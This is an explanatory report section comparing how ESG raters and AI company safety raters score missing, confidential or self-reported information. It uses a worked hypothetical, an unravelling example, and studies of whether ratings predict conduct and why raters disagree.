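Two more assumptions help show how the rules differ. First, Alder and Birch each have two practices they would never let a rater publish, such as how they guard their model weights. Second, outsiders can check four of the ten practices without a company's help, such as whether it runs a public bug bounty. Alder and Birch each follow three of those four, and Cedar follows two.

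| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Practices the company really follows* | *7* | *7* | *5* |
| Count only public evidence | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Count answers if the rater can publish them | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Count confidential answers too | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Count only the questionnaire | 7 | No score | No score |
| Rater drafts the report, company corrects it publicly | 5 | 3, or 5 if it corrects the draft | 5 |
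| Estimate each gap at a low fixed value (0.3) | 7 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| Estimate each gap from companies that answered | 7 | 7 | 7.9 |
| Publish a range | 7 | 3 to 10 | 5 to 10 |
| Score public evidence, show participation separately | 3, answered | 3, silent | 5, silent |
| Compare only what outsiders can check | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Silence counts as zero in the first three rules, in the corrected draft and in the separate participation score. The estimates and the range use all of Alder's answers, including the confidential ones.

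A perfectly accurate safety rating would score Alder and Birch equally, two points above Cedar. Counting only public evidence still gives Alder and Birch equal scores, but puts both below Cedar. If questionnaire answers count, Alder and Birch score two to four points apart even though they are identical.

Alder followed four of the seven practices it hadn't documented publicly, so a rater who estimates from the companies that answered gives Birch four sevenths of a point for each of the seven practices Birch hasn't documented publicly. Birch's estimated score is exactly right, but Cedar's is nearly three points too high because Cedar has already published everything it does.

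The ranges contain the right score for all three companies, but Birch's and Cedar's overlap so much that a reader can't tell which company is better. Only the comparison on four checkable practices ranks the companies correctly, and that result depends on which four are used. If Cedar followed all four, it would come first.

### Counting only public evidence

Ranking Digital Rights, which rates technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression, counts only what companies publish. In its 2022 rating of 14 digital platforms, a company got 100 points on a question for full disclosure, 50 for partial and 0 if the researchers found none. Companies could comment on their draft results but had to point to public evidence to gain points.

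MSCI (2017), one of the largest ESG raters, advertised its method with the words "No questionnaires". It combined company documents, data from governments and non-profits, and 2,100 media sources.

Some raters that used to accept private information have stopped. Under ISS STOXX's *Non-Public Information (NPI) Policy* (2026), analysts began refusing all non-public company information on 11 May, including internal policies and codes of conduct. Sustainalytics checked what it would lose before making a similar change. Its *Improving Transparency for Investors* reports that non-public information affected only about 1 per cent of the firm's 8,000 indicators and 5 per cent of its companies.

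AI raters would lose much more, since companies supplied new information on about a sixth of the indicators in the 2024 transparency index. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap isn't surprising, because large listed companies have published sustainability reports for decades, while AI companies' safety reporting is new and patchy.

A rater who counts only public evidence rewards companies for publishing documents. A company can exploit this most easily by publishing a well-worded policy and not enforcing it.

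### Counting answers

A rater that counts only the answers it can publish still keeps most of the information from a questionnaire, and both AI indexes do this. ISS STOXX has a weaker rule, under which a company that confirms or corrects its data must agree to let all users of the research see what it said. Those users are mainly investors, so the company's own staff may never see a false claim it makes.

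S&P Global accepts confidential evidence for its Corporate Sustainability Assessment (CSA). The assessment covers more than 13,000 companies in 62 industries, with about 100 questions for each (S&P Global, *How our approach to ESG Scores is evolving*, 2023). Participating companies send supporting evidence, which can include internal documents, and S&P Global promises in its *CSA Documentation* to treat everything they submit as confidential. For companies that don't take part, its analysts fill in the questionnaire from public sources.

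S&P Global argues that public reports leave too much out. It estimates that about 17 per cent of the core factors it assesses are not widely reported, are missing from reporting standards or need more detail than companies usually publish. It sells the resulting data, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the estimate is plausible.

Confidential answers can be at least as strong evidence as published ones. A rater who promised confidentiality could have asked Z.ai for the report on its emergency test, though the public would then have to trust the rater's reading of it. A company can also exploit confidentiality by sharing only its most flattering documents.

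The Access to Medicine Index, which ranks 20 large drug companies on what they do for people in poorer countries, also relies heavily on company submissions. It counts some research projects whose details it keeps confidential. That makes sense for drug development because early disclosure could help a competitor. AI companies' plans for unreleased models raise a similar problem.

On more than 40 per cent of S&P Global's questions, a company earns points only for public information. On the others, private evidence also counts, but the company can earn extra points by publishing it. *Proposed Changes to the 2026 S&P Global Corporate Sustainability Assessment*, by the sustainability consultancy Anthesis, describes a plan to require or reward public evidence on a few more questions.

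AI raters could copy this mixture. They could require a public safety framework, since it is partly meant to let outsiders hold the company to its promises. They could also accept private evidence on how the company guards its model weights.

### Scoring only the questionnaire

CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data, relies the most on companies' answers. It scores only what a company writes in its response and generally ignores links and attachments. Cedar would get no score, even though it has published everything it does.

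This rule saves the rater a lot of searching and avoids giving one company credit for a document that the rater happened to find. But it makes companies restate what they have already published. Anthropic, for example, would have earned little for its 2026 answer to the Future of Life Institute about emergency response, because the answer consisted of links.

Scoring only the questionnaire also rewards skill at filling in questionnaires. BSI, a standards and certification company, advises companies to begin with CDP's scoring method and says much of the work that earns points "is already underway". The advice is fair, but a company that follows it can raise its score without reducing its emissions.

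CDP sells similar help itself. According to CDP's *FAQs*, companies in its Reporter Services programme get a review of their draft response before they submit it. Most companies also pay a fee to take part ($3,250 or $7,650 in North America). MSCI's *Procedures of Engagement with Rated Items* rules out advising companies on how to improve a rating. Raters of AI companies should follow MSCI, because a rater that sells coaching has a reason to reward the companies that buy it.

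### Letting companies correct a draft

A rater can also fill in the report for the company and ask the company to correct it. Corporate Knights (2025), which ranks large listed companies on sustainability, starts with mainly public data and then contacts the companies it is considering so they can verify the data. The companies don't have to submit anything or pay.

Companies may be more willing to check draft scores than to write their own reports, because checking takes less work and a company that has seen its draft score has a stronger reason to reply. Most companies in the first transparency index contested their draft scores, while fewer than a third of the developers approached in 2025 wrote their own reports, though this comparison is rough.

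A company could exploit this rule by correcting only the mistakes that lower its score. A rater could discourage this by asking for evidence on a few claims that the company didn't dispute.

AI could make it easier to draft a company's questionnaire answers from its public documents. CDP is introducing a feature that reads a company's existing reports and suggests answers, which staff can edit or ignore. If a rater sent each AI company a questionnaire filled in this way, the company could no longer plausibly say it was too busy to reply.

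### Giving silence a zero or no score

Scoring a missing answer as zero is the simplest rule and gives companies a strong reason to reply, but on a question about conduct, it gives a company that doesn't answer the same score as one with the worst conduct.

CDP used to give silent companies a failing grade. Insurance Journal's *‘Far Too Many’ Companies Fail to Disclose Environmental Data, CDP Shows* (2022) reported that more than 29,500 companies got an F for not responding or for providing too little information, while just over 330 made the A list. A reader could easily have mistaken those Fs for a judgement on the companies' environmental records. CDP now marks these companies "Did not disclose" and gives letter grades, from A to D-, only to companies that submitted enough information to score.

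The new label is more accurate, though it probably embarrasses companies less than an F. CDP can rely less on embarrassment because much of the pressure to answer comes from the investors and large customers on whose behalf it requests the data. CDP says more than 22,100 companies disclosed through it in 2025. The Future of Life Institute and the transparency index's researchers ask mostly in their own name. An AI company would find their questions harder to ignore if a government that buys its models were asking too.

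MSCI's *ESG Ratings Methodology* (2024) has a useful rule for extreme cases. A company that doesn't disclose who sits on its board gets no score for corporate governance, because too much of the assessment depends on that fact. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral each an F for governance, although some reviewers found little to evaluate. It could have withheld the grade instead. But withholding grades would also help companies that wanted to avoid a bad one, so the rater would have to show a missing grade as prominently as an F.

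### Estimating what a company didn't disclose

S&P Global scored missing answers as zero until 2023, when it began to estimate some of them with statistical models. It does not estimate answers for questions that require public information, and its estimates exclude the points that companies earn for transparency.

Under its 2024 method, which it used until March 2026, MSCI treated missing information in several ways. A company that didn't disclose its injury rate, for example, got 3 out of 10 for safety performance, which is below average but not the worst score. If a company didn't disclose whether it had a governance policy, MSCI assumed it had none. On some environmental measures, MSCI assumed that companies operating mainly in highly regulated countries met at least a basic standard, and also gave them 3 out of 10.

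Scoring silence more strictly for policies than for performance makes sense if policies are easy to publish, because a company that has one would normally publish it. This assumption doesn't fit AI companies well. Meta and Mistral both say they have whistleblowing policies, but outsiders can't read either one in full.

MSCI's assumption about regulated countries resembles the credit that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers seem to have given Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud for Chinese law. MSCI's is better in one respect, because readers can see how large the credit is and what it is for.

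Any estimate used in place of a missing answer helps companies whose real performance is below it. Under MSCI's rule, a company with a real score of 1 gained two points by hiding its injury rate. The problem is much worse if the rater uses the average of the companies that answered.

Suppose five companies deserve scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and each knows that if it doesn't answer, it will get the average score of those that do.

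| Companies that answer | Score for silent companies | Who then stops answering |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 30 and 10 |
| 90, 70, 50 | 70 | 50 |
| 90, 70 | 80 | 70 |
| 90 | 90 | Nobody |

This is the unravelling argument in reverse. If the rater estimates silent companies' scores generously, companies stop answering until only the best company still does, and the rater gives all five a 90. Real companies would not react so neatly, but a rater should set its estimates for silent companies well below the respondents' average.

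Estimates are even less attractive when there are few companies. S&P Global's models can draw on about 210 companies per industry on average. The AI Safety Index covers nine, and only one of them disclosed how quickly it must deal with whistleblowers' reports, so any estimate for the other eight would be a guess based on that one company.

S&P Global publishes both an ESG Score, which includes estimates, and a CSA Score, which gives zero for missing answers. The gap between them shows how much a company's ESG Score depends on estimates, and a small rating could easily copy this practice. S&P Global (2025) gives itself a CSA Score of 69 and an ESG Score of 70, so estimates hardly affect its own result.

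Keeping the old score also lets users compare years after the rule changes. Only about 5 per cent of companies' ESG Scores moved by more than 10 points between 2024 and 2025, according to S&P Global's *How an engaged, transparent approach provides a higher quality view* (2026). In the AI transparency index, five of the nine companies that appeared in both editions moved by more than 10 points over the same period, but the researchers had replaced more than half the indicators. If they had also scored those companies on the old indicators, readers could tell how much of the movement came from the change in indicators.

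### Publishing a range

When a company doesn't answer, a rater can score it as a range, using the worst-case bounds described earlier. This is less harsh than a zero and doesn't require guessing the missing answer. Companies can narrow their range by answering, and the method works equally well for a few companies or thousands.

Wide ranges don't give readers the ranking they want. A company might also prefer a wide range. Birch could stay silent and advertise that it "may score up to 10", a claim it couldn't make if it answered truthfully. Raters can prevent this by ranking companies by the lower end of their ranges. This produces the same ranking as scoring silence as zero, but readers can see which positions are uncertain.

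The AI Safety Index would need a different kind of range, because its reviewers use judgement to grade whole domains. Each reviewer could give one grade that assumes the worst about the missing facts and another that assumes the best. For a company like DeepSeek, the two grades might be far apart, and readers would learn more from seeing both than from a single F.

### Separating participation from practice

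A rater can also take participation out of the main score and report it separately. ISS STOXX, for example, has a rating for disclosure alone, which investors can use to see how open a company is. Its *E&S Disclosure QualityScore Methodology and Research Process* (2026) rules out estimated data in that rating.

The AI Safety Index instead includes participation in the grade for information sharing. The Future of Life Institute's scorecard already shows which companies answered, so the institute could remove participation from the grade without hiding that information.

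Scoring only whether a company returned the questionnaire would give full credit for a mostly empty form. Counting the answered questions would be better, but a company could fill every box with something vague. The rater would have to judge whether each reply answers its question, which it should do before scoring the answers anyway.

When S&P Global introduces a new question, companies at first earn points just for disclosing the information. As reporting improves, S&P Global starts to score their performance. In 2025, 60 per cent of its questions asked for figures, and for 77 per cent of those it also took account of how the figures had changed and how they compared with other companies'. One such figure is the rate of injuries that cause lost working time.

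Raters of AI companies could begin the same way, by giving companies credit for disclosing how many safety staff they have or how long outsiders had to test a model. Scoring performance later would be harder. A lower injury rate is clearly better, but a company that reports more dangerous behaviour in its models may simply have looked harder for it.

### Comparing only what outsiders can check

If a rater leaves out every indicator that needs a company's help, a company's silence doesn't affect its score. The AI Safety Index comes closest to this in its current harms domain, which relies on benchmarks and public incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a C- in that domain and Meta got a D-, although Meta finished well ahead of both overall.

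This shows that the order of these three companies depends on the kind of evidence. Meta's lead comes partly from documents and answers that the two Chinese companies haven't matched. Meta's overall rank may still be right, since the domain covers harm from today's products and not preparation for more dangerous models.

The main drawback of this rule is that it leaves out much of what a safety rating is meant to assess. Outsiders can't check who can stop a release or how a company treats staff who raise concerns. Companies would also have a reason to focus on what outsiders can see, such as the benchmarks the rater uses. The rule therefore works better for checking a ranking than for producing one.

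### Combining documents with bad news

Raters also have to decide how much a scandal should count against a good policy. MSCI's 2024 method used a formula. Analysts first scored how well a company managed an environmental or social risk, from 0 to 10, and then subtracted up to 5 points for controversies. They judged each case by how serious the harm was and how many people or places it affected. A severe case lowered the score by 2.5 points if it pointed to a structural problem in the company and by 1.7 if it didn't.

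MSCI could also treat a case as more severe if the company had punished employees for voicing concerns. That would be a sensible rule for AI companies, because silencing staff makes all of a company's other statements harder to check.

The Future of Life Institute gave Meta's whistleblowing policy 4.7 out of 10, and deducting 2.5 points for the Wynn-Williams case would leave 2.2. The institute's reviewers also marked Meta down for the case, but nobody outside the panel can tell by how much. A formula makes the penalty visible, though someone still has to judge whether a case is severe, which deducts 2.5 points, or moderate, which deducts 1.3. The formula also penalises companies that attract more press coverage, unless the rater allows for that when judging the cases.

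### Do ratings predict conduct?

In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2009), Aaron Chatterji, David Levine and Michael Toffel tested whether KLD's environmental ratings predicted companies' later conduct. KLD, then the most widely used rater of corporate social responsibility, listed companies' strengths and concerns separately. Companies with more concerns went on to pollute slightly more and break more environmental rules, but the strengths predicted neither outcome.

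This suggests that AI raters should be wary of giving much credit for good policies and should take past failures seriously. But the test was possible only because American regulators collect figures on pollution and violations. Nobody publishes a comparable yearly count of unsafe conduct by AI companies.

The small number of AI companies is another obstacle. With nine companies, the correlation between ratings and later conduct would have to be about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual level (1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship). A correlation as weak as the one for KLD's concerns would be impossible to detect, so for now nobody can show whether any AI safety rating predicts conduct.

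### Why raters disagree

Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six ESG raters in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Different ways of measuring the same thing accounted for 56 per cent of the disagreement, different choices of topic for 38 per cent, and different weights for 6 per cent. MSCI cites research that found its ratings were among the least correlated with other raters' scores, and attributes the low correlation to its distinctive method.

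The AI Safety Index and the transparency index agree more closely. Their scores for the eight companies in both latest editions have a correlation of about 0.84, even though one index mainly rates safety and the other openness. This figure is very uncertain because it is based on only eight companies. Treating them as a random sample gives a range of about 0.3 to 0.97 for the true correlation, which includes the ESG average. The eight also exclude IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which lead the transparency index but which the Future of Life Institute doesn't rate.

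The finding about measurement probably applies to AI company ratings better than the exact percentages do. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind largely because they look at different documents and use different criteria. Raters who want to understand their disagreements should therefore compare how they score a particular practice before they argue about weights.

Agreement between ratings of AI companies can also mean less than it seems, because they can share sources. The Future of Life Institute's own reviewers do its grading, but the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence in its safety frameworks domain and AI Lab Watch's list of research in another. If SaferAI overlooked a document, the institute's reviewers might miss it too.

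Berg and colleagues also found that a rater that scores a company highly in one category tends to score it highly in others. The rater's overall impression of the company may be influencing the separate scores. The AI Safety Index could have the same problem, because its reviewers know which company they are grading and many grade more than one domain.

### More disclosure, more disagreement

Dane Christensen, George Serafeim and Anywhere Sikochi found in *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (2022) that ESG raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. The pattern also appeared when new laws forced companies to disclose. Raters disagreed more about results than about policies, and disclosure seemed to increase disagreement about results the most.

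One likely reason raters agree more about companies that disclose little is that they fall back on similar assumptions. When a company discloses a lot, they must decide what the information means. Two reviewers may easily agree on an F for a company that has published almost nothing. But if they read OpenAI's long description of its outside tests, one might admire the number of testers while the other objects that the testers finished late. Agreement about a company that discloses little therefore doesn't show that its grade is accurate.

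The finding may well apply to AI companies, because it concerns how people interpret evidence and doesn't depend on a large sample. Nobody outside the Future of Life Institute can test this, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. It could publish the highest and lowest grades for each company in each domain without naming the reviewers. Readers would then see whether the panel disagreed more about Anthropic, which discloses a lot, than about DeepSeek.
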